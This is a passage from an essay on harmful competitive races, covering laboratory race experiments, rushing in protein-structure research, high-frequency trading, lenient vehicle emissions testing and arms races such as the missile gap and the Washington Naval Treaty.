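| Fifteenth | 20% | 81% |

Each participant in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment ran only one race. They responded weakly to the cap, about as one would expect from beginners, and might have responded much more strongly by their tenth race.

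Practice may also reduce differences between people. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2017) found that conscientiousness and agreeableness affected cooperation in repeated games, but only temporarily. Economists often concentrate on experienced players because they want to know where behaviour settles. Beginners may be the better guide to arms races and races to build powerful AI. A government might get only one try at such a race, so its leaders' first instincts could matter more than the survey's main results suggest.

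### Does falling behind make people race harder?

Economists have long used experiments to study patent races, in which firms invest over several stages and the first to finish takes the prize. One well-known model predicts that the leader will invest more than the follower, and that the follower will invest less as the gap grows, until the leader is effectively racing alone. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, found little support for this. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and a widening gap did not leave the leader racing alone. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, but investment rose with progress in general, so being tied may not have been the reason.

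A later experiment tests the effect of position more clearly because the experimenters assigned the head starts. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people run ten races each, with a new random opponent in each race. The first to reach 16 points won 20 units. In each round, players could add 0, 1 or 2 points at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units, and each got a bonus point if both invested. Every player started some races ahead, some behind and some level.

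In theory, tied players should always invest 2. If the gap is two points or more, the leader should invest 1 and the follower should give up. When both start from zero, they should together earn 10.4 of a possible 16.8 units. If one starts two points ahead, there should be no waste, and the pair should earn all 17.2 units available.

Tied players did invest the most, averaging about 1.7 points per round, compared with about 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. Pairs wasted less when one player had a head start, but still wasted some because followers kept investing when they should have quit. The differences between positions grew in the second half of most sessions, which suggests people were learning. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

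People eased off when they fell behind in the patent race, whereas Fernández Domingos and Han found some signs of the opposite in their AI race game. The rules could explain the difference. Followers in the patent race pay for their effort and usually get nothing back, while an unsafe move in the AI race game earns more immediately, and a player who loses escapes the risk. Whether players who fall behind become reckless may depend less on how losing feels than on who bears the loss if they fail to catch up.

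A rule that makes the prize depend more on winning can speed up one racer and discourage another. Kassab and Xie describe a 2018 experiment by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which stronger competition in the product market led neck-and-neck rivals to invest more and laggards to invest less.

But people don't adjust to every change in the rules. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes to the rules determine whether firms keep competing or one gains a permanent lead. The players' strategies changed far less than the theory predicts, and in most versions of the game one player ended up with an entrenched lead. A regulator who relied on the theory might fine-tune an incentive and see hardly any change in behaviour.

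### The experiment still missing

None of these studies varies both the people and the rules of a harmful race enough to compare their effects. The closest is an earlier experiment by Proto's team, which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe. The team sorted players into two groups by their scores on an intelligence test. When another round was very likely, the groups started out alike, but the high scorers learned to cooperate with experience. When another round was less likely, the groups behaved alike throughout. The effect of the players' intelligence therefore depended on the rules, much as the effect of enmity depends on the number of teams in Armstrong's model.

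Experimenters could do the same with the AI race game. Several weeks beforehand, they would measure how competitive, trusting and spiteful people are, perhaps by including Sheremeta's contest for a prize of zero. They would then form pairs of two competitive people, pairs of two easygoing people and mixed pairs. Each kind of pair would play under each set of rules. In one version the winner would take the prize, and in another the players would share it equally. A setback could hit only the player who caused it, or both. Everyone would play at least ten races, so that the results covered both beginners and experienced players.

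Some participants should also play against a recording of an earlier player's moves, and be told that it is a recording. The payoffs would be the same, but there would be nobody to beat, fear or punish. If these participants chose Unsafe as often as those facing a human rival, rivalry would explain little of that choice. *Facing the Grim Truth* reports a similar experiment, in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against robots. Differences in reasoning ability predicted how many errors people made, and other personal differences predicted a lasting bias towards cooperation. Expectations about another person's kindness cannot easily explain the second finding, because the opponents were robots.

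This study would be expensive because it would have to test whether competitive people respond more to a winner-takes-all prize than easygoing people do. That means comparing two differences, which in a balanced design takes about four times as many players as detecting a single difference of the same size. Even with enough players, the experimenters could assign the rules at random but not the dispositions. Competitive people may also be younger, richer or more used to games, and any of these could be the reason they race.

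## Races created by institutional rules: scientific priority, fast trading and customer pressure

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely choose which rules people work under, but they sometimes find similar people working under different rules. Studies of protein research, stock trading and vehicle testing use these differences to show how much of a race comes from the rules.

### The priority rule in science

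Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. This priority rule encourages hard work and prompt publication, but a scientist who spends an extra month checking a result risks losing the credit to someone faster. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin complained that one form of the rule, naturalists' practice of attaching the first describer's name to each species, put a premium on "hasty and careless work".

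In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that teams that lost a race to publish a protein's structure received 21% fewer citations. A penalty of that size can create a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a careful paper is worth 100 to a lab that publishes first and 79 to one that publishes second, and rushing lowers either value by 5%. A lab that rushes always publishes before a careful one, and labs working at the same speed have an even chance of coming first. The table shows the expected value of a lab's paper.

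| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 89.5 | 79 |
| Lab rushes | 95 | 85 |

Each lab does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, though both would do better if both were careful than if both rushed. If the penalty for coming second were 8% instead of 21%, each lab would do better by working carefully, whatever its rival did.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein looked for actual rushing among biologists who work out the structures of proteins. These biologists usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model to the results. They deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on measures the depositor can't manipulate. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures into an index of quality: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits data held back for checking,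 and how much of the protein bends at unlikely angles. The archive also records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the structure, which shows how long the later part of the work took. Hill and Stein counted two teams working on the same protein as racing if the second had already deposited its structure when the first team's became public.

This measure catches only late-stage races, and scientists may rush because they fear a rival who doesn't exist. Hill and Stein therefore also estimated each structure's potential, meaning the citations it was likely to attract given what scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from. They compared high-potential structures (the 90th percentile) with low-potential ones (the 10th). In ordinary university and company labs, about 6% of the low-potential structures were in a race, and the figure was almost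 4 percentage points higher for the high-potential ones. Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might simply be harder to solve, but adjusting for their size and complexity shrank the quality gap by only about 10%. Careless scientists might also choose the most important proteins. When Hill and Stein compared structures from the same head of lab, however, a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations remained. (The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.)

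Structural-genomics groups provide a comparison that comes closer to testing the effect of institutional rules. Governments fund these groups to map a wide variety of proteins, and the groups care much less about publishing first.

| | Ordinary labs | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures that appear in a published paper | 83% | 19% |
| Structures in a priority race | 8% | 3% |
| Time spent on high-potential proteins, compared with low | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more |
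| Quality of high-potential structures, compared with low | 0.65 standard deviations lower | 0.26 lower |

Ordinary labs and structural-genomics groups did about equally good work on the least important proteins. Quality fell in both as proteins became more important, but it fell about 0.4 standard deviations further in ordinary labs, and Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition. The smaller fall in the structural-genomics groups may mean that important proteins are harder in ways the size measures miss, or that these groups also care somewhat about being first. The structural-genomics groups finished their structures about a year sooner on average, since they seldom had a paper to write, so working fast does not by itself ruin quality.

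Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and randomly varied what they were told about rivals. Those told that another team was very probably working on the same thing expected to submit a paper in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that probably nobody was. The group facing a likely rival also scored 3.4% lower on an index of the checks they would do before submitting. Because the assignment was random, the scientists' characters can't explain these differences. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. But the projects were imaginary, and only about one in ten of the biologists contacted replied.

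Society may want important results quickly, even if they are rough, provided that others can improve them with little work, but this is rarely possible with protein structures. A second team that wants a better structure usually has to start again with a new crystal. If a rushed team takes six months and a careful one takes a year, the field spends eighteen months of work on what one careful team could have produced in twelve. Later teams eventually made up about three-quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement took three years on average.

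Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The top of the range includes every repeated structure, even those no better than the original. Counting only repeats that improved quality gives $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion.

Structural biologists once had a custom that restrained races to publish first. A scientist who had crystallised a protein could announce it, and others would usually leave that structure alone, so the race ended before the long work of building the model began. The custom collapsed as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and scientists now keep their projects secret. Some journals have since promised to treat papers that come second like any others, which reduces the penalty for coming second without requiring scientists to be less ambitious.

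### Trading in millionths of a second

Most stock exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this rule for a costly race between trading firms.

Suppose a firm offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00 each. The price of a closely related investment then rises, and everyone sees at the same moment that the shares are now worth £10.01. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, and its rivals send messages to buy the shares before it can. The exchange has to handle one message first. If that message comes from a rival, the rival makes £10 at the firm's expense.

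In fast trading, a tiny advantage in speed decides which firm profits, so each firm pays for faster computers and connections. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, gives the example of a private cable built in 2010 for $300 million. Once every serious competitor has an equally fast connection, none is ahead, but any firm that gave up its connection would lose. Ordinary investors also pay, because firms that offer to buy or sell expect to lose some of these races and quote slightly worse prices to cover their losses.

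Races are hard to detect in standard market data, which show only the trades that succeed. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, used 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. There was about one race per minute for shares in each of the 100 largest companies. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

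Each race was worth about half the smallest step by which a price can move. Together they acted like a tax of £5 on every £100,000 traded. Aquilina and his colleagues estimate that similar races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

Nobody can become angry or excited in ten millionths of a second, so emotions in the moment don't affect an individual trading race. People decide months ahead whether to pay for a faster cable, and a love of winning might make them pay too much. But a calm person who only wanted profit would also have a good reason to pay for one.

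Budish and his colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together in an auction. In the example, the seller would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't cancel in time, the rivals would have to outbid each other until the price reached about £10.01, and the seller would keep the gain. Being ten millionths of a second faster would help only if the news arrived in the last ten millionths of a second before an auction, which would happen about one time in 10,000. The firms would have almost no reason to buy more speed, even if they were as greedy as before.

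In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that such auctions could also make markets safer, because traders would no longer have a reason to make their software less reliable for the sake of speed. Aquilina and his colleagues estimate that getting rid of the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. They based this estimate on races under the existing rule, not on results from an exchange that had changed it. Defenders of fast trading say that it makes markets more efficient and helps investors buy and sell more easily. Batch auctions might keep many of these benefits because they would not ban fast computers.

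### When customers want a lenient test

Competition for customers can make firms careless when the customers do not want care. Cars in New York State need to pass a regular emissions test, usually at a private garage. The state fixes the price of the test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere in the period studied, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to that garage the following year, and a loyal customer might spend $2,000 a year on servicing and repairs.

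In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. On average, a garage's pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each additional rival, roughly one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times that effect.

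These are small effects. Other studies, mainly of older kinds of test, estimate that inspectors fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail, so rivals within two blocks may explain only a little of the cheating. But a garage with no close neighbour may still compete with one a mile away, so the comparison may understate the full effect of competition.

Bennett and his colleagues also tested whether garages that are close together become more lenient by learning tricks from each other, rather than by competing for customers. They looked at 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and found that these did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition had no clear effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages. It affected new garages, which badly need customers, about four times as much as established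 ones.

Competition raised pass rates mainly where the test was easier to cheat. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing it from the car's computer, but some of the car's self-checks then show as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from before the 2001 model year and only one for newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and made almost no difference for the newer ones. This may be partly because the newer cars had fewer faults to hide, but the result suggests that a regulator can weaken such a race by making the test harder to cheat, even if the number of rivals stays the same.

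This case fits the definition of a harmful race only loosely, because the harm falls mainly on the people who breathe the exhaust rather than on the garages. The garages may even gain as a group, since old cars that stay on the road need more repairs.

### How outside competition reaches the staff

A lenient garage keeps its customers, but its inspectors usually earn an hourly wage. Undercover investigations have found few bribes to individual inspectors, so the pressure to be lenient probably comes from the garage.

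Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, used more than three million vehicle tests from a northern US state to follow inspectors who worked at more than one garage. They estimated each garage's leniency from the results of the other inspectors there, allowing for each car's model, age and mileage. Inspectors' pass rates moved towards that of the garage they were working for almost as soon as they started there. As in the rule test, this comparison follows the same people as their circumstances change, in this case their employer. Inspectors also kept some standards of their own, and those who did the most tests changed the least.

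Pierce and Snyder's results don't show whether managers gave orders, inspectors feared losing their jobs or they just copied their colleagues. Promotion is another way competition can affect people who would prefer to be careful. Suppose an engineer values an extra month of testing at 3, because she would feel easier about the product. She and a colleague are competing for a promotion worth 20. Each has an even chance if they take the same time, but if only she takes the extra month, her chance drops to 30%. She would then lose 4 in expected value, which is more than the 3 she gains from testing, so she signs off early. If only her colleague takes the month, she gains 4 in expected value, which again outweighs the 3. He faces the same choice, so both sign off early, though their chances would have been just as good if both had taken the month.

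A bonus for launching on time can encourage people to rush even when they have no colleague to beat. A manager whose next budget depends on the launch has a reason to set a tight deadline and favour staff who accept it. The directors may agree to this because investors would otherwise move their money to a faster rival. Everyone involved could privately prefer more testing, but each would personally lose from a delay, while most of the harm from a faulty product would fall on others. Staff at AI companies may face similar pressures.

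There is less direct evidence for these links than for the outside contests. Bennett and his colleagues mention a 2009 study in which Benjamin Edelman and Ian Larkin found that competition with colleagues made university professors more likely to inflate their download counts by fraudulently downloading their own papers. *Novel processes and metrics for a scientific evaluation rooted in the principles of science* (2017) reports a Nuffield Council on Bioethics survey in which 58% of respondents knew of scientists who felt tempted or under pressure to compromise standards. A third of respondents under 35 had felt this themselves. These figures don't show how many gave in, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

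Career incentives can also slow scientists down. According to *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* (2015), biologists want papers in elite journals because these help them win grants and promotions. As more of them compete for the same space, the journals can demand more experiments for each paper. Everyone then works longer for the same number of places. Institutional rules can therefore reward the same scientist both for publishing first and for delaying publication to collect more data.

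### Objections to blaming the rules

People partly choose the rules they work under. Scientists who love winning may join university labs, while calmer ones may prefer structural-genomics groups. Some of this sorting probably happens, but most of the quality gap remained among structures from the same head of lab, and sorting can't explain why scientists gave different answers to randomly assigned questions. Everyone in these studies had already chosen a competitive career, however, so the evidence shows how the priority rule affects scientists who want credit. It might have little effect on people who don't. Hiring can also favour those who cut corners, and *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) argues that poor methods can spread this way even if nobody intends it.

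Rules also come from people with their own motives. Stock exchanges sell fast data and space for traders' computers next to their own, so they profit from the race and have a reason to keep the rule that causes it. Some states hand vehicle testing to private garages because it promises lower costs and more choice, though environmental campaigners saw the danger as early as the 1970s. States can instead run the tests themselves. In a survey that Pierce and Snyder describe in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, 27 states licensed competing private firms to inspect vehicles and 11 used their own test stations.

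Dispositions can therefore matter indirectly, through the people who write the rules. Those people need not be hostile or competitive, and they may not be in the race themselves. A state that wants cheap tests can accidentally make garages compete with each other. Under the priority rule, the racers and the rule-makers overlap, because scientists judge each other's papers and grant applications. Even so, a scientist who stopped caring about priority would still have to compete with and be judged by colleagues who did care.

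The last objection is that competition often improves quality. *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) reports that astronomers regard competition as healthy when rival groups check each other's results. Hill and Stein don't recommend less competition in science overall, because it also encourages effort and may attract the best researchers. But competition improves whatever it rewards, which isn't always quality. Astronomers can gain by finding a rival's mistake, but a garage gains by overlooking faults in a customer's car. Protein researchers could also check each other's work, but they usually had to pay for a new experiment to do so, and by then the first team already had most of the credit.

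## Arms races between states: fear, leaders and domestic interests

A stock exchange can change the rule that makes its traders race, but nobody has that authority over governments, so arms races are a good test of the claim that the structure of a contest is enough to cause a race. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson gave that claim its best-known mathematical form. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reviews later research on his model.

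### Richardson's equations

Let x be the arms of country A and y those of country B, measured for example in billions spent per year. Richardson described how fast each grows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction terms, k and l, measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The fatigue terms, a and b, measure how much the burden of its own arms holds each country back. The grievance terms, g and h, measure what each country would add to its arms even if its rival had none, for instance because of an old territorial claim.

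If B's arms stayed fixed, A's would settle at the level where growth stops, which is (ky + g)/a. One extra unit of arms in B therefore leads A to hold k/a more. B then responds to A's increase by adding l/b for each of those units, or kl/ab in total. If kl/ab is less than 1, each response is smaller than the one before and the race dies down. The race is therefore stable when

ab > kl

Suppose fatigue is 0.4, reaction is 0.2 and grievance is 10 in both countries. Then ab (0.16) exceeds kl (0.04), so the race is stable, and each country settles at 50. If both grievances double, the race still stops, but at 100 for each country.

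Now swap the numbers, so that fatigue is 0.2 and reaction is 0.4. Two countries that start at 50 reach about 222 after five years and 689 after ten. Removing both grievances slows them to 136 after five years but doesn't stop them. Grievance sets the level of arms in a stable race, while reaction and fatigue decide whether the race runs away. (Strong goodwill, which is a negative grievance, can still put a runaway race into reverse if it comes early enough. With a grievance of −20, the two countries at 50 would disarm, but above 100 they would keep racing.)

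Adding a third country can make a stable rivalry unstable. If fatigue is 0.4 and each country reacts to each rival at a rate of 0.25, arms levels would settle between any two of them. They would not settle among all three, because each country would then react to two rivals at a combined rate of 0.5, which exceeds fatigue.

Richardson's grievance, fatigue and reaction terms do not correspond neatly to dispositions, institutions and structure. A hostile government may react more strongly to the same weapons, so the reaction term may also reflect dispositions. Smith points out that the fatigue term could equally stand for bureaucratic inertia or for the speed at which a country moves towards a target. Richardson himself said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Unlike Baliga and Sjöström's leaders, who arm because of what they expect of each other, Richardson's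 countries respond only to arms that already exist.

### What the spending figures show

Richardson tested the model on the two alliances that fought the First World War. Their military spending grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, as the model predicts for a runaway race. But as Smith explains, spending can grow exponentially for other reasons. If arms firms and generals in each country push its budget up by 10% a year, spending will look just like it would in a race, even if neither government responds to the other. Both countries might also be responding to a third country.

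A better test is whether a country's spending responds to its rival's after accounting for its own past spending. Smith reports that most surveys of this work find limited evidence of any stable relationship. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. The results also depend on choices such as which exchange rate to use. A poor fit therefore doesn't refute the model, and a researcher who tries enough versions may find one that fits.

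Nikolaidou and Smith's *Arms race models econometric applications* describes escalation in Richardson's model as no country's fault once it has started. Many people reject that description of the Cold War. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American policy institute, published the argument that American programmes since the 1960s were reactions to opponents' weapons and aggressive policies, and did not drive those opponents to arm. If so, the Soviet reaction term in Richardson's model was close to zero, and so was the product kl. The race could not then have run away, and American restraint would not have slowed the Soviet build-up.

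That claim is clear, but the spending figures are too ambiguous to settle it, and there is reason to be wary of it because people are commonly too quick to blame a rival's character. Historical cases with good records of what each side believed are more useful evidence.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, compares American intelligence forecasts from February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers that later analysis found.

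| | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The gap favored the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer of these missiles in place than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

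Several groups gained from the mistake. Higher estimates of the Soviet force strengthened the Air Force's case for its own programmes. The Democrats could accuse a Republican administration of neglecting the country's defence, and Senator John F. Kennedy did so in his 1960 presidential campaign. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the common story that officials kept the truth from Kennedy until he took office. Kennedy had heard lower figures from officials but preferred the Air Force's. The Arms Control Association notes the more general problem that governments often pay firms for technical advice about threats those firms could win contracts to counter.

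Soviet leaders had their own reason to exaggerate. Nikita Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles, and a CIA paper that June treated this as fact. Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. Most of the missiles didn't exist, but as in the security dilemma, a bluff meant to make the Soviet Union safer encouraged the United States to arm.

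Self-interest probably explains less of the error than the story suggests. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was within the range that the other agencies accepted, and even the lowest figure in that range was at least 35 times too high. The State Department had no missiles to buy, but it too favoured the high end. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, favoured the low end. Nobody had much evidence. By February 1960 American intelligence had not identified a single Soviet launch site, and analysts relied largely on test flights and estimates of what Soviet factories could produce.

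The Air Force's forecasts rose well above the others only for later years, and the formal disagreement was about Soviet intentions. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, believed that the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority. Most of the other agencies thought the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and perhaps to strike first if war seemed certain. A judgement about the Soviet Union's disposition therefore added about 200 missiles to the Air Force's forecast for 1963. We can't tell whether Walsh held that view because it suited the Air Force or would have held it anyway.

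Correcting a forecast was also politically damaging. An expert panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15, so the panel concluded that the programme was not a crash effort. When the administration told Congress that its forecasts now reflected what the Soviet Union probably intended to build, rather than what it could build, senators demanded to know why the method had changed. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, was another Democrat hoping to win the presidency in 1960.

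In late 1961, better intelligence showed that the Soviet Union did not lead the United States in missiles. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. If fear of a Soviet lead had been the only reason for the American build-up, the new intelligence should have slowed it sharply. Domestic pressure may explain why it didn't, but so may fear of what the Soviet Union would build next.

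### Why states want nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan thought most of his colleagues relied too heavily on fear of foreign threats to explain nuclear weapons programmes. His paper *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) set out three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb to protect itself against a threat. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves people inside the state, such as politicians who want votes and scientists or officers who want larger programmes. In the norms model, building the bomb or giving it up symbolises what kind of country a state is.

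Real programmes offer some support for each model. Japan faced nuclear-armed neighbours but relied on American protection, as we would expect from the security model. Fuhrmann and Horowitz describe in *When Leaders Matter* (2013) how members of India's Atomic Energy Commission decided in 1969 to build a small reactor without the prime minister's permission, which fits the domestic model. Charles de Gaulle regarded a French bomb as essential to national independence, which sounds like the norms model. But he also doubted that France could depend on its allies in a war, so the same decision fits the security model.

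*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* defends the security model against Sagan. It compares several countries' decisions and concludes that security concerns shape domestic politics and norms, so the other two models cannot replace it. This is a fair point about countries with dangerous neighbours, where a politician can win votes by pursuing a bomb partly because voters are afraid. But domestic politics can also shape security concerns. During the missile gap, people with domestic interests affected how large the foreign threat appeared.

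The choice of model matters for prevention. An ally's promise of protection may persuade a frightened country not to build a bomb, but it will do little to restrain a laboratory that wants a bigger budget or a president who finds depending on an ally humiliating.

### Testing whether leaders matter

Sagan's models mostly leave out who is in charge. Comparing a country before and after a change of leader can give a misleading measure of the leader's effect, because a crisis or an economic slump may have caused the change. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore looked at 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so they come close to replacing leaders at random. They excluded assassinations because political trouble may lead to them.

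They compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. Because a new leader could be better or worse, they tested whether growth changed in either direction by more than it usually does in that country. It did, and they estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Nearly all of this effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth.

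Jones and Olken also looked for changes in armed conflict, both between countries and within them, and found nothing unusual. This is weak evidence that leaders don't matter for war, because wars are rare and 57 leaders' deaths may be too few to reveal an effect. The measure also counts only conflicts that kill people, so it would miss a leader who ended an arms build-up in peacetime. Like any replacement test, the method detects a leader's influence only if the successor is different.

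Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, collected data on the military backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state since 1875. They expected leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat to be the most aggressive, because they would be familiar with force but not have faced its dangers. In the 2012 draft, these leaders had an 18% chance of starting a military dispute in a given year, compared with 12% for leaders who had never served. Former rebels had a 17% chance, compared with 11% for all other leaders.

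The effect of a leader's military service without combat depended heavily on institutions. It raised the chance of a dispute by about 14 percentage points more in the most autocratic states than elsewhere, where it made almost no difference. Combat veterans were also more aggressive than other leaders only in severe autocracies and military regimes. Democracies may restrain such leaders once they are in office, or voters and parties may keep the most aggressive ones out. The effect of having been a rebel did not clearly depend on the type of government.

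Fuhrmann and Horowitz found a similar pattern for the pursuit of nuclear weapons, which bears more directly on arms races than disputes do. Among 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000, former rebels were more than six times as likely as others to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz think that people who have fought for power prize independence, distrust allies' promises and accept more risk. Rebels may also tend to win power in countries that have more reason to want a bomb. The result held when the researchers compared leaders of the same country and allowed for civil wars and coups, though these comparisons cannot rule out every difference in circumstances.

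These averages are a poor guide to any particular leader. The University of Pennsylvania's *Political Science Prof at Penn Explores ‘Why Leaders Fight’* reports that Horowitz, Stam and Cali Ellis later combined many features of leaders' lives into a scale of how much risk they were likely to take. One of their examples of a leader prone to conflict is Germany's Kaiser Wilhelm II, who had served without seeing combat. But in an article for Cambridge University Press they accept that backgrounds don't predict behaviour perfectly. Jimmy Carter had also served without seeing combat, and few people remember him as warlike. *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank study, makes a similar point about Jones and Olken's work, which shows that leaders matter in general but reveals little about any one of them.

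### How much did Gorbachev matter?

The Soviet Union went through something very like Jones and Olken's experiment, though it is not on their list. Three Soviet leaders died of natural causes in 28 months. The arms race continued when Yuri Andropov replaced Leonid Brezhnev in 1982, and again when Konstantin Chernenko replaced Andropov in 1984. Mikhail Gorbachev took over when Chernenko died in March 1985. In December 1987, Gorbachev and the American president, Ronald Reagan, agreed to destroy all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A year later, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return.

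Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), explain the Soviet retreat mainly by economic decline. The Soviet economy was falling behind, the military took a very large share of it, and confrontation cut the country off from advanced technology abroad. In Richardson's terms, fatigue was rising. On this view, most leaders would eventually have had to retreat. Robert English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002) that decline did not determine how the country responded. A different leader could have carried on for years, or become more repressive at home and more hostile abroad.

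The timing somewhat favours English. The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1970s, yet three leaders before Gorbachev kept up the race. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range ones, and Brezhnev's government refused. Gorbachev accepted a similar deal, although it required his country to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But the Americans had put their new missiles in Europe by then, so the two governments faced slightly different situations.

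Other facts suggest that a new leader was not enough to end the race. By most estimates, Soviet military spending kept rising in Gorbachev's first years. The party leadership may also have chosen him partly because it knew the economy was in trouble, in which case some of his influence was an effect of economic decline. Reagan took part in both the build-up and the cuts, so a lasting disposition of his can't explain why the race ended.

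I think decline made restraint attractive to any Soviet leader, and that Gorbachev's beliefs strongly affected how soon and how peacefully that restraint came.

### A treaty that stopped one race

Governments can also stop a race without a change in attitudes or a new leader. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned to build many battleships. In 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It fixed American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, required the three navies to scrap many ships and stopped nearly all new battleship building for ten years.

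The treaty changed the rules of the contest without making the navies less ambitious. There was still no authority above the governments to punish a breach, but a battleship takes years to build and is almost impossible to hide, so each government could hold back without much fear that a rival would secretly get ahead. In Richardson's terms, the treaty cut each country's reaction to other countries' battleships to almost nothing.

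The same motives soon led the navies to compete in cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. It took another treaty, in 1930, to limit that competition. Then officers who resented the ratio gained influence in Japan, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. They had stopped the race without much changing the dispositions behind it, but they lasted only as long as every government preferred them to racing.

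### The races that never began

Historians mostly study the arms races that happened, which can make a common condition look like a sufficient cause. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of rival states, each side fears the other in 80 pairs, and 20 of those 80 end up in an arms race. Something besides fear must explain why these 20 pairs raced and the other 60, which were equally fearful, did not. Someone who studies only the 20 races finds fear in every one and may conclude that fear explains them.

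The studies of leaders' backgrounds partly avoid this problem, because they include the many leaders who neither started disputes nor sought nuclear weapons. But they examine one country's actions at a time, and a race involves at least two countries. To study races in the same way, researchers would need a list of the pairs of states that could have raced, and it is hard to decide which pairs to include.

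Argentina and Brazil were long-standing rivals, and both had secret programmes to enrich uranium. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and neither built a bomb. India and Pakistan had a similar opportunity, but both built bombs. They had fought several wars, and India also had China to worry about. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, had both recently replaced military governments with civilian ones. With only two pairs, it is impossible to say which of these differences mattered most.

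## When competition selects the racers, whatever their motives

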